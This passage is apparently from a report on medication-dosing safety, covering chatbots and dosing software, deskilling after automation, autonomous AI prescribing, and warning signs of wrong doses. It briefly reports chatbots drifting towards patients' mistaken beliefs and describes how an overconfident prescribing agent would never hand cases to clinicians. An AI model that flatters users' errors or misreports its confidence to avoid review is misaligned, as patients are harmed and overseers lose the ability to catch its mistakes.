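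Mohsen Bayati, one of the researchers, explains that a general model is less suitable because training barely penalises it for a small change of wording, such as "weekly" to "daily". The sentence is still fluent, and in most writing the slip would hardly matter. But for methotrexate, which people with arthritis take once a week, it would mean a sevenfold overdose and could kill the patient.

Broader evidence supports software that assists with medication. LaRocco and colleagues cite a 2023 review of AI for medicines in primary care, in which 71% of studies reported fewer preventable errors, including overprescribing and harmful interactions. All the systems in the review assisted a clinician, and given the review's date, few can have been chatbots like today's. The result fits Lyell's experiment, in which correct alerts prevented most of the dangerous prescriptions.

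A chatbot is likely to be most useful for checking a dose if the clinician writes the order before consulting it. A wrong answer can then, at worst, lead her to change a correct dose, while a right one can remind her of something she forgot. If she asks for the dose first, she has no estimate of her own to compare with the chatbot's answer.

### Do the errors add up?

Seugling reports that a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in late 2026 argues that doctors' and chatbots' reasoning errors add up instead of cancelling out. This disputes the assumption that a doctor and a chatbot make different mistakes and so check better together than either does alone.

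A chatbot could leave a doctor more confident in a wrong dose than if she had not asked. For example, she might wrongly assume that her patient's kidneys are normal and leave them out of her question. The chatbot would then propose the usual dose, which she already had in mind. She would take the agreement as confirmation, although both answers depend on the same wrong assumption.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots and clinicians tend to make the same errors. Models drifted towards patients' mistaken beliefs in the simulated consultations above. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study in *NEJM AI* in which models showed the same kinds of cognitive bias as doctors, in many cases more strongly.

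An invented example shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose that in 1,000 dosing decisions the doctor alone would be wrong 200 times and the chatbot 100 times. In the first column, their errors are unrelated. In the second, the chatbot still makes 100 errors, but most are in decisions the doctor alone would also get wrong.

| | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 780 |
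| Only the doctor wrong | 180 | 120 |
| Only the chatbot wrong | 80 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 80 |

If the doctor looks up the dose properly whenever she and the chatbot disagree, and they propose the same dose whenever both are wrong, 20 wrong doses get through when their errors are unrelated and 80 when their errors are shared. The doctor could not easily notice the difference. With shared errors, she would disagree with the chatbot only 140 times instead of 260, so the arrangement would seem more reliable even though it lets more wrong doses through.

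Even then, 80 wrong doses are far fewer than the 200 she would have ordered alone, so "stacking up" is too strong if she investigates every disagreement. The errors add up when she also accepts the chatbot's own mistakes, as some of Qazi's physicians seem to have done, or when its agreement leads her to skip a check she would otherwise have made.

### Prescribing without a clinician's signature

A bill in the US Congress, H.R. 238, would go further and allow an AI to qualify as a prescriber. Utah is running a pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic processes prescription renewals for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. The US drug regulator had not cleared any autonomous prescribing service when LaRocco and colleagues wrote their paper.

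LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 American clinicians with authority to prescribe. Three-quarters were physicians, and 86% already used AI in their work. No more than 5% supported letting an AI issue new prescriptions without a clinician's sign-off, whether the drug was low-risk or high-risk, and support was no higher for renewals of high-risk drugs. Renewals of low-risk drugs had more support, at 23.5% for straightforward patients and 14% for medically complex ones. The researchers recruited through email lists at several institutions, so the exact percentages may not represent American prescribers as a whole, but opposition exceeded 83% for every category of new prescription, which leaves little doubt that most prescribers oppose the practice.

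Most respondents would not permit autonomous prescribing unless the agent stopped and passed a case to a clinician whenever its confidence fell below a set level. This safeguard works only if the agent's confidence is well calibrated. An agent that always reported high confidence would never pass on a case, so its wrong doses would go through unchecked. Developers can measure confidence by asking the model to rate its own certainty or by comparing its answers to the same question over many runs. LaRocco and colleagues want proof of calibration for individual decisions, because a good average accuracy doesn't show which prescriptions to doubt.

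They also asked what the agent should show clinicians when it defers to them. If several treatments are reasonable and the evidence doesn't favour one, as with fluids in sepsis, respondents preferred a summary of the options. If the agent has seen too few similar patients, as it might with a boy who has NEMO deficiency syndrome, they leaned towards no recommendation. LaRocco and colleagues favour no recommendation in the second situation because automation bias means that a dose with no sound basis would still influence the person reading it.

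After a bad outcome, respondents held health systems, regulators and AI companies more responsible than individual doctors or patients. They accepted more responsibility when they had agreed with the agent on a case it had referred to them. The national federation of American medical boards is stricter. In its 2024 policy, quoted by Ashoo (2026) in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, the federation holds physicians "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI while acknowledging that they may be unable to explain how the system reached its recommendation.

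## Dose knowledge after calculation is handed to software

The experiments described so far were too short to show whether years of relying on software reduce clinicians' knowledge of doses. The move from paper charts to preset electronic orders is a good case for studying this, because many hospitals have made the change and many of their staff remember both systems.

On a paper chart, an intensive care doctor who wanted noradrenaline wrote down how much of the drug to put in the syringe, what to dilute it with and the range of doses the nurse could give. The nurse then worked out the pump rate:

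rate (ml an hour) = dose (micrograms per kg per minute) × weight (kg) × 60 ÷ concentration (micrograms per ml)

If an 80 kg patient needs 0.1 micrograms per kg per minute from a syringe holding 4 mg in 50 ml (80 micrograms per ml), the pump should run at 0.1 × 80 × 60 ÷ 80 = 6 ml an hour. With a preset order, the doctor picks the drug from a list and the computer fills in the rest.

### The erosion argument

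People who fear that staff will lose their knowledge of doses reason roughly as follows:

1. Clinicians calculate fewer doses.
2. Without the practice, they forget what the usual doses are.
3. They begin to treat the dose on the screen as the normal one.
4. They seldom hear about their errors, so nothing corrects a false idea of what is normal.
5. They therefore object to fewer wrong doses.

Few people doubt that dosing software leads clinicians to calculate less, since hospitals buy it partly to spare them the arithmetic. It is less certain that clinicians also become worse at recognising a wrong dose, because a nurse who has stopped calculating may still remember the usual dose, or may look it up if they have forgotten it.

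### What intensive care staff have forgotten

The most direct testimony comes from interviews about AI with 59 intensive care staff in 24 countries, reported in *Building a house without foundations?* (McLennan, Fiske and Celi, 2024). Two nurses from wealthy countries, whom the paper quotes together, said they had forgotten how to calculate noradrenaline "quickly on the spot". When they used paper, they had done the calculation every hour, until it was "drilled in your head". They wondered "what do I do now?" if the computer went down. A pharmacist recalled that doctors used to become familiar with doses by writing them out, and worried that they would struggle if they lost the preset orders.

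McLennan and colleagues summarise such concerns as the deskilling of staff "who can no longer do certain tasks themselves". The quotations support a weaker claim, because although the nurses said they had forgotten things themselves, the pharmacist only asked whether doctors would struggle. McLennan and colleagues don't report how many of the 59 had lost a skill or seen a colleague lose one. Most of the 59 worked in units that still kept some or all of their records on paper.

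The nurses had also forgotten a formula, which is different from forgetting what a reasonable dose looks like. A nurse who can't reproduce the calculation may still know that 6 ml an hour is an ordinary rate and 60 is not, which is enough to catch a tenfold error. Knowing the ordinary rate would help less if someone had made up the syringe at double strength, with 8 mg in 50 ml. The right rate would then be 3 ml an hour, and the familiar 6 would give twice the intended dose. To notice that, the nurse has to understand how the rate depends on the concentration.

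Interviews can't establish how common or how serious the forgetting is. Nobody tested these nurses before or after their unit went electronic. People are often poor judges of their own skill, so a nurse who thinks she has forgotten the calculation might still get it right, while a confident colleague might get it wrong. Even nurses who had become slower might recover the skill with five minutes' revision. The pumps, the standard syringes or the nurses' duties may also have changed along with the charts.

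Testing clinicians without the software, before and after it is introduced, would give stronger evidence. The test would have to score recognition of wrong doses separately from arithmetic, and it would need a comparison group still using paper, because clinicians also learn from a year's experience. Researchers could count dosing errors during computer failures, but this is a rougher test because staff lose access to patients' records and may be using unfamiliar forms. A rise in errors would not by itself show that they had forgotten the usual doses.

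### When the screen sets the norm

In *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, Ross Koppel and colleagues (2005) surveyed and interviewed junior doctors at an American teaching hospital and found that some read the drug strengths on the ordering screen as clinical guidance. The screen listed the strengths that the pharmacy stocked. If patients usually needed 20 or 30 mg of a drug but the pharmacy bought it in 10 mg units, the screen showed 10 mg, and a doctor might order that as the usual or lowest effective dose.

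A doctor can make this mistake without having lost any knowledge, because someone who rarely prescribes the drug may never have known the usual dose and takes the nearest number as a guide. In Koppel's example the number reflected a purchasing decision, much as the 15,000 units on Felicity's order screen were the contents of an adult syringe. The study shows that displays can mislead people about what dose is normal, but it doesn't show that the same doctors would have known better with a paper chart that showed no number.

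In *A qualitative exploration of the impact of a hospital electronic prescribing*, McLean, McLean and Bennie (2024) interviewed ten junior doctors at a Scottish hospital about a preset bundle of medicines for dying patients, including opioids and the sedative midazolam. Specialists had chosen the doses. The doctor selects the bundle once, and the system fills in every drug and dose, which the doctor can then change. All ten had also prescribed on paper.

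Overall, the doctors felt more confident and competent with the bundle. One felt most secure prescribing this way because the information was already there and "I can trust it". Another put the chance of leaving something out at "next to zero", unless whoever built the bundle had made a mistake.

A third doctor thought she had found such a mistake. The bundle allowed levomepromazine, which relieves agitation and sickness, at most every two hours, whereas the guidelines allowed it hourly. She worried about relying on the design "because we will follow the design". She evidently still knew the guideline, but a colleague who had learned about the drug only from the bundle would think two hours was the rule, and might hesitate to give a distressed patient a second dose after one hour.

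The same process can teach doctors the right treatment. One doctor said that without the bundle she would have prescribed any anti-sickness drug, perhaps cyclizine, not knowing that levomepromazine works more broadly. Another had once mistakenly ordered these medicines intravenously and thought the bundle would have prevented it. Whether a doctor's idea of a normal dose improves or worsens therefore depends largely on who chose the displayed doses and how carefully they checked them.

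Confidence is also a poor measure of knowledge. Eight of the ten doctors were interviewed between May and August, towards the end of their first year of practice, when they would probably have felt more confident anyway. Several of the doctors knew the interviewer, a pharmacist, from work. McLean and colleagues didn't test the doctors' knowledge or count their errors, so it's unclear whether the doctors' greater confidence was justified. One doctor did fear a "thoughtlessness" in prescribing by bundle, and wondered whether it nudged her towards treating patients who might not need it.

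### Feedback and the number of objections

Doctors who receive little feedback can stay wrong about a dose for a long time. For *Learning from electronic prescribing errors* (2022), Chu, Kumar and colleagues sent a questionnaire to all 89 doctors in their first two years of practice at a group of three English hospitals with electronic prescribing. Of the 25 who replied, 17 said they did not always hear about their own prescribing errors, and 21 said any feedback they got was unplanned. A pharmacist might correct the order and mention it casually, or the doctor might have gone off shift and never find out.

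This supports the claim that feedback is scarce, but gives little reason to blame the software. The survey took place in 2018, after the change to electronic prescribing, and had no comparison from the years of paper charts. Chu and colleagues note that structured feedback on paper prescriptions had required laborious manual audits, whose results arrived late. The doctors hoped that an electronic system would make feedback quicker. They differed in what they wanted from it, but in the follow-up interviews and focus group they gave priority to errors involving allergies, omissions and unnecessary drugs, not dosing errors.

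The last step, that clinicians object less, is difficult to test by counting objections. Suppose 20 in every 100 handwritten orders are wrong and software cuts that to 5. A pharmacist who catches 70% of errors will raise 14 justified queries before the change and three or four after it, a fall of about three-quarters with no change in her skill. To find out whether her skill had changed, the hospital would also have to count the errors she missed.

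The intensive care interviews do contain one sign of habitual approval. In most of the fully electronic units, staff had to verify automatically recorded data at regular intervals, but participants admitted that people often confirmed large amounts without checking them in detail. These data were mainly measurements such as blood pressure. Confirming them this way shows that staff deferred to the machine, which they could do without having lost any knowledge of doses.

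### A measured fall in colonoscopy

The nearest thing to a measurement of skill after exposure to AI comes from colonoscopy. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Specialists judge one another by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems mark possible growths on the video as the doctor watches.

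Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that acquired an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The AI was then on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

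| | Before AI arrived, without AI | After AI arrived, without AI | After AI arrived, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. Rates fell for most doctors and rose for four.

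Each of these doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years' experience on average. They also worked without AI in nearly half of their examinations in the second period. Lack of practice is therefore an unlikely explanation for a fall within about three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. If so, the doctors could still recognise an adenoma but were searching less carefully. The equivalent in dosing would be a prescriber who knows that enoxaparin builds up in kidney failure but no longer thinks about kidney function unless a warning appears.

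The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients off their waiting lists. They did almost twice as many examinations in the second period as in the first. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for the examination. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they couldn't tell whether examinations became quicker as the clinics got busier.

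The figures for examinations with AI make the result harder to interpret. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than the same doctors had achieved without it in the first. An earlier randomised trial found that this AI system raised detection by about a fifth. If it did the same here, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 21% of these patients without it (25.3 ÷ 1.2), close to the 22.4% they found in the later examinations without AI. The drop could mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas and the doctors' skill hadn't changed, or that the doctors had become less careful whether or not they were using AI.

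Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, thinks some differences between the patients probably remained after adjustment. She also notes that these doctors' detection rate was low from the start, well under the American target of 35%, so the finding may not apply to stronger performers. Within the study, though, rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest. At one centre, the rate fell by 12 percentage points from 39.7%. Better doctors may lose more, but an unusually high rate also tends to fall when measured again, even if nothing else has changed.

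The doctors did not get measurably worse at finding the most dangerous growths. They found about the same number of advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and they found cancer in six patients in the first period and eight in the second. These numbers are too small to be very reassuring.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, accept that the effect is real but object to calling it a loss. They describe it as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise one part of a task less and turn their attention to another, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel wall. In their view this is safe as long as hospitals preserve the abilities that people need when the software fails or misleads them. Spotting a wrong dose is one of those abilities, so the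 argument gives hospitals no reason to let it go. Replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, the Polish researchers called their own work "hypothesis-generating". *Augmentation or erosion?* similarly classes the result as a signal, the label it gives to evidence from a single study or a design open to confounding.

### Studies that found no lasting loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such fall in a later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

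| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was switched off, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a true fall from 28% to about 23%. The AI had not measurably changed their detection while it was on, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

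The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the study measured their unassisted examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would do little to help a hospital whose prescribing system fails for an afternoon, because its staff, like the Polish doctors, would be working without a tool they had used the day before.

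Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, and the others showed no significant change. However, doctors may have improved through ordinary experience over those three years, which could have hidden a loss of skill from using AI.

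*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, highlights a different result, that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI as in those with it. The letter suggests that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. The study was observational, so the patients may have differed in ways nobody recorded. If the suggestion is right, the harm occurs while the AI is on, so testing doctors without AI would miss it.

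Colonoscopy is an imperfect guide to dosing. An endoscopist has to search continuously by eye and may never notice a growth if her attention lapses, whereas a prescriber can look up a dose, reread it an hour later or ask a pharmacist. But an endoscopist working without AI knows she has to search, while a nurse with a preset order may not realise there is anything to look for.

### The case for handing over the arithmetic

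Paper charts were less safe than the erosion argument can make them sound. Chu and colleagues cite an estimate that prescribing errors affect 7% of hospital inpatient orders. McLean and colleagues review studies of paper prescriptions for dying patients, which found that unsuitable doses and wrong intervals were common.

Trials of dose calculators show how often people make errors when they calculate doses by hand. In *Impact of a clinical decision support system on pediatric drug dose prescribing*, Higi, Schmitt and colleagues (2023) asked 52 Swiss doctors and pharmacists to work out doses for 18 invented children. For six of the children, they used the official product information and a pocket calculator. For another six, they used PEDeDose, a program that looks up the dose and calculates it. For the other six, they could look up doses in PEDeDose but had to calculate by hand.

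The odds of an error were about 12 times higher with the product information and a pocket calculator than with the full PEDeDose program. If people make mistakes in 20% of calculations by hand, as the researchers assumed when planning the trial, the program would cut that to about 2%. It also reduced the time needed by 45%. Looking up the dose in PEDeDose without using its calculator did not substantially reduce errors, which suggests that much of the benefit came from automating the calculation.

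Higi and most of his co-authors had ties to the company that makes PEDeDose, and every participant practised with its calculator before starting. These are reasons to want an independent trial, although a few minutes' practice is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

A simulation at a London hospital trust, using a program called Touchdose, had similar results. Twenty-four prescribers made errors in 34 of 120 orders (28%) with their usual resources and in 8 of 120 (7%) with the program. Doses more than 25% outside the recommended range fell from 22 to 6. Error rates for everyday prescriptions are probably lower, because the researchers chose less common drugs so that prescribers couldn't rely on memory.

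These results make it hard to argue that erosion makes patients less safe overall. If colleagues catch three-quarters of the errors in orders worked out by hand, seven of the 28 wrong orders in every 100 would reach patients. With the program, only seven orders in 100 are wrong before any checking, so patients would be no worse off even if colleagues lost all ability to notice errors. If colleagues used to catch fewer than three-quarters, patients would be better off with the program and no checking.

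That comparison treats all errors as equally harmful, and it leaves out rare software faults, such as a wrong default, that affect many patients at once. The errors that remain when prescribers use a calculator may also be harder to catch. Five of the eight errors made with Touchdose happened because the prescriber took the wrong details from the patient's case. Neither trial asked anyone to judge whether the program's answer was wrong, and neither tested people again after months of using it. The trials show that software should do the arithmetic, but they don't show how relying on it affects clinicians' own knowledge of doses.

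### Clinicians who never learn to calculate

The nurses who had forgotten how to calculate noradrenaline doses had once done it every hour. Staff who start work in a hospital with preset orders may never do it. A before-and-after test would miss this problem because it looks for the loss of a skill that these staff may never have learned. Researchers would have to compare people who trained with the software to people who trained without it, at the same career stage and on the same doses.

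The evidence on trainees again comes from colonoscopy, and it conflicts with some experts' fears. In a letter printed alongside one by van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that trainees may learn to wait for the AI's markers and never develop a good endoscopist's systematic search. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less far over the image when AI was on. But Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures when they later worked independently. Only six doctors took part, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference. In the Norwegian trial, only the inexperienced doctors benefited from AI, and they did no worse than before once it was withdrawn.

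A preset order shows the right dose without the reasoning behind it, whereas an AI that marks a growth shows the trainee what she should have seen, so she can learn from it. A junior doctor who selects a bundle repeatedly may learn the numbers well and still not know which of them should change when a patient's kidneys fail. One of the Scottish doctors didn't know about the local guidance the bundle was based on.

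Training without software doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Few of the Australian students in Lyell's experiment had trained on an electronic prescribing system, yet without alerts they missed about half of the dangerous prescriptions. Blaming software for new doctors' weak grasp of doses would require evidence that earlier doctors were better at the same age.

Some dose knowledge may not depend on calculation. Nurse 8, who discovered Felicity's overdose, remembered that she rarely gave a child more than 5,000 units of dalteparin. She could have learned that just by giving the drug to many children and noticing the totals. A new nurse can learn it the same way from preset orders that are nearly always right, provided she reads the number each time and doesn't just scan the box.

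## Signs that a recommended dose is wrong

Nurse 8 recognised Felicity's overdose partly because she remembered how much dalteparin a child usually gets. The table compares eight possible signs of a wrong dose across the two overdoses and the earlier example of 80 mg of enoxaparin twice a day for an 80 kg patient with severe kidney failure.

| Sign | Dalteparin, England | Septra, San Francisco | Enoxaparin in kidney failure (invented) |
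|---|---|---|---|
| Dose per kilogram | 987 units/kg instead of 100. Staff saw that the total was high, but apparently nobody divided it by her weight before Nurse 8 | 160 mg/kg instead of about 4. Alerts appeared, and the doctor and pharmacist dismissed them | 1 mg/kg, the usual dose |
| Units | Correct | mg/kg instead of mg. Nobody noticed | Correct |
| Number of tablets or syringes | One full syringe instead of a small amount from a vial. The pharmacist wondered about this, then accepted it | 38½ tablets instead of one. The nurse noticed, but gave them after scanning | One syringe, as usual |
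| Change from the last dose | None after the first dose, which reassured staff | 38½ times his dose at home. Apparently nobody compared them | None |
| Inputs | Weight missing from the prescribing system | Weight correct | Weight correct, kidney result ignored |
| Organ function and drug levels | Blood test not due until after the fifth dose | None reported | Creatinine clearance below 30 ml per minute, the only sign |
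| Packaging | Purple banner instead of orange. Only Nurse 8 acted on it | Sealed and barcoded as usual | As usual |
| Patient's condition | Blood in the stomach fluid, which staff blamed on the feeding tube, then bloody vomit, which prompted Nurse 8 to investigate | Tingling and confusion, which led staff to the error | Normal until bleeding starts |

In both real cases, staff noticed an unusual quantity before they gave the drug, but they traced the error only after the patient had symptoms. Symptoms come late and can often be explained by something else. Pablo's tingling began just past midnight and was worse two hours later, according to HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015).

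The form of the drug affected how odd each overdose looked. Pablo's tablets filled half a cup (GBH, *When Technology and Patient Care Collide*, 2016). Felicity's overdose was 0.6 ml of liquid in a prefilled syringe, and the box had her name on it and an instruction to give the full amount.

### What makes a sign informative

An odd feature of an order is evidence of an error only if it is likelier when the dose is wrong than when it is right. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the sign when the dose is wrong divided by its probability when the dose is right. It converts the odds of an error before the clinician sees the sign into the odds afterwards:

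odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose 1 order in 100 is wrong, and 60% of wrong doses fall outside the formulary's range. On an ordinary ward, perhaps 2% of correct doses also fall outside it. Wrong doses are then 30 times as likely as correct ones to be outside the range, and a dose outside it has a 23% chance of being wrong. On a ward like Felicity's, where doctors often depart from the formulary on purpose, perhaps 20% of correct doses fall outside the range. Wrong doses are then 3 times as likely to be outside it, and the chance of an error is only 3%.

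Her nurses could have learned much more from the same formulary by checking how far the dose was outside the range. If one in ten wrong doses is at least ten times the formulary dose, but only one in 10,000 right doses is, then a dose that high has a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and a 91% chance of being wrong.

The absence of a sign is also evidence that a dose is right, though often weak evidence. On the ordinary ward, 40% of wrong doses are within the range, so finding that a dose is within it lowers the chance of an error only from 1% to 0.4%.

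Several signs are stronger evidence than one only if they are independent. Pablo's 38½ tablets, 6,176 mg and 160 mg/kg all expressed the same dose. Felicity's full syringe and the purple banner on its box both followed from the number 15,000. The banner was still useful, because someone who had not read the number might notice it. HSIB notes that the lower doses used on the ward came in boxes with orange or grey banners, so a correct dose would rarely have come in a box with a purple one.

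### When someone has already approved the dose

An approval is evidence that a dose is right only if the person checking is more likely to approve right doses than wrong ones. If a pharmacist recalculates every dose and approves 98% of right ones and 20% of wrong ones, she is about five times as likely to approve a right dose as a wrong one. If a hurried colleague approves every dose that comes with a specialist's note, whether it is right or wrong, his approval of those doses should not reassure anyone.

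HSIB's adviser counted seven successive checks before the error came to light. If seven checkers each independently catch half of all errors, the share that gets past all of them is

0.5⁷ = 1/128, or about 0.8%

If all seven checkers rely on the same note, about half of the errors still get through, because the last six accept whatever the first accepted.

Even a modest tendency for checkers to miss the same errors removes most of the benefit of having several. Suppose one wrong order in five has a misleading note or screen that would fool anybody, and each checker independently catches 62.5% of the others. Each checker still catches half of all errors, but 20% get past all seven, and adding more checkers of the same kind would make almost no difference.

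Independent checks seem to be rare in practice. Westbrook's team observed more than 5,100 drug administrations in a children's hospital (*Outdated, overused and ineffective*, 2026). Hospital policy required two nurses to check independently in nearly 70% of them, but they did so in only 1%. In 93% of checks, the nurses shared information while checking.

Two people can also check separately and still make the same mistake. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), distinguishes errors that arise in one person's mind, such as a slip in arithmetic, from those with an external cause, such as a badly designed label. A second person will rarely make the same slip but can be misled by the same label. ISMP Canada gives another example of an external cause, a poor display of numbers and decimal places.

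Felicity's order may have had this kind of cause. The pharmacist who approved it noticed only the "15", and a colleague suggested to HSIB that the prescribing doctor might also have seen "15" when he picked the syringe. Betsy Lehman's fatal cyclophosphamide overdose in 1994 may be another example. PSNet reports that a second breast cancer patient received an identical overdose around the same time, which is hard to explain as one person's lapse.

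A nurse who hears that a colleague has approved a strange dose needs to know whether the colleague checked it against the child's weight and the formulary, or only against the electronic order.

### Errors that staff catch and miss

Staff are much better at checking a drug against its prescription than at recognising that the prescribed dose is wrong. Pfeiffer (2020) notes that checking against the prescription takes attention, while recognising a wrong dose takes critical thinking.

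In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) tested whether 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses would catch a wrong vial and a wrong weight-based dose in a simulated case of adult sepsis. According to ISMP's summary, nurses using single checks caught the wrong vial 54% of the time but the wrong dose only 9% of the time. Nurses using double checks caught the wrong vial 100% of the time and the wrong dose 33% of the time. The trial was small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the wrong dose was much harder to catch in both groups.

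In a simulation of chemotherapy checks, which ISMP also cites, ten nurses found 80% to 90% of the infusion pump programming errors but none of the 30 clinical errors, which they could recognise only by judging whether the order suited the patient. A revised checklist told them to stop and ask whether the order made sense, but this made no difference.

ISMP says that double checks can catch up to 95% of errors, but these results suggest that the figure may be too high for wrong doses. One of the studies behind it concerned dispensing errors, which a checker can often find by comparing the product with the order. ISMP calculates that catching 95% of errors would reduce an error rate of 1 in 10 to 1 in 200. If double checks catch only a third of wrong doses, as in the sepsis simulation, the rate falls only to about 1 in 15.

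A clinician can handle a drug correctly without judging the dose. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, nurses, healthcare assistants and doctors worked through a simulation with planted hazards. Almost all (95%) drew up the correct volume, but only 55% noticed that a drug was the wrong strength or form. When they had to double-check, 48% checked the dosage, and even fewer did each of the other parts of the check.

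Detection may be even worse in routine care. In *Medication errors in a cohort of pediatric patients with acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, Vázquez-Cornejo, Morales-Ríos and colleagues studied children in their first phase of treatment at a Mexican hospital. Staff intercepted only 3.7% of the errors that began in a prescription, and 94.8% of wrong-dose errors continued through the later steps.

### Tenfold and smaller errors

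Most of these studies sort errors by type, and direct comparisons of tenfold errors with smaller ones are hard to find. In principle, larger errors should be much easier to catch. Suppose two-thirds of correct doses of a drug lie between about 0.7 and 1.4 times the usual dose, and that doses follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A clinician who knows this spread perfectly, judges by the number alone, and queries any dose above the level that only 5% of correct doses exceed would catch almost every tenfold overdose. She would catch about 63% of twofold overdoses and 31% of doses that are 50% too high.

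Staff miss many tenfold errors. Paediatricians and hospital pharmacists in Wales reported 50 tenfold errors in children over two years from July 2017, of which 43 were overdoses. Staff stopped 30 of the 50 (60%) before the child received any of the wrong dose. The true proportion may be lower, because the count leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

The intensive care doctors in the Imperial simulation did better, stopping 83% of extreme doses, but the researchers had prompted them to judge each one. Nurses in the sepsis simulation had to find the dosing error while doing other work, so the gap between 83% and 9% is weak evidence of a difference between the two professions.

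Pharmacists and other staff who advise prescribers can catch both gross and moderate errors. *Are pediatric drug errors occurring in your ED* describes two orders that Mialon, who answers prescribers' questions in an emergency department, stopped before anyone gave the drug. One was for 110 mg of the anaesthetic ketamine for an 11 kg child, a tenfold overdose. The other was for the antibiotic gentamicin at the standard 2.5 mg/kg for a 100 kg child. The error was visible only in the total dose of 250 mg, which is two to three times the adult maximum of 80–120 mg.

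### Counting tablets, vials and syringes

A single dose rarely needs more than two or three tablets, vials or syringes, so a larger number is a reason to check with a pharmacist. Clinicians can use this test without knowing the drug. One patient's daughter saw that the label on his liquid medicine allowed up to 7.5 ml, which would have required eight of the 1 ml syringes supplied. She called the pharmacist, who confirmed that the upper limit should have been 0.75 ml.

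Clinicians have ignored much stranger quantities. In the fatal phenytoin case described earlier, the nurse collected 32 vials and needed two infusion bags to give the dose. PSNet reports that several doctors and nurses and a pharmacist were working within 100 feet of the nurses' station, but nobody commented as she gathered the vials. The nurses who came to resuscitate the patient immediately noticed the heap of vials. They first saw it when the patient was already dying, whereas the nurse who gave the dose had built it up one vial at a time.

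A similar error happened with acetylcysteine, the antidote to paracetamol poisoning. MDedge's *Massive Acetylcysteine Overdose to Treat Acetaminophen Overdose* reports that a patient who needed about 2.5 vials received 30. The Hospitalist adds that this emptied the pharmacy's supply, and that at least one pharmacist, two nurses and two physicians missed the error.

MDedge advises clinicians to recheck the dose if they are carrying 30 vials into a room or preparing a dozen syringes for one patient. Elizabeth Manias, who wrote the PSNet commentary, wants staff faced with an unusual task to ask whether the order is correct instead of instinctively getting it done. She also says the dispensing machine should have let the nurse take no more than four vials of phenytoin without a further check.

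The number of vials is most useful as a warning sign where correct doses nearly always need just one. In a review of injectable prescriptions on one children's unit, a single vial was enough for 95% of doses, so needing a second was a good reason to recheck the order.

The sign fails in the smallest patients. Chappell and Newman (2004), in *Potential tenfold drug overdoses on a neonatal unit*, found that nearly a third of intravenous prescriptions were for less than a tenth of a vial, so a nurse could give ten times the prescribed dose without opening a second vial. *Key Points on Medication Errors*, from the EMSC Innovation and Improvement Center, an American programme for children's emergency care, warns that tenfold errors are more likely in smaller children, for whom the whole overdose may fit into one syringe. The rule would have stopped Pablo's tablets but not Felicity's single adult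 syringe.

### Errors that leave no visible sign

If a prescriber orders the usual dose of enoxaparin without looking at the kidney result, the order is equally likely whether or not the patient's kidneys work. The order therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it provides no evidence that the dose is wrong for that patient. A nurse who became more willing to object based on the order alone would just query more enoxaparin orders at random.

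Most twofold overdoses within a drug's usual range can be recognised only from the patient's own data, because the same dose would be right for someone else. Even the clearance implied by a vancomycin dose is useful only when clinicians can compare it with an accurate kidney result.

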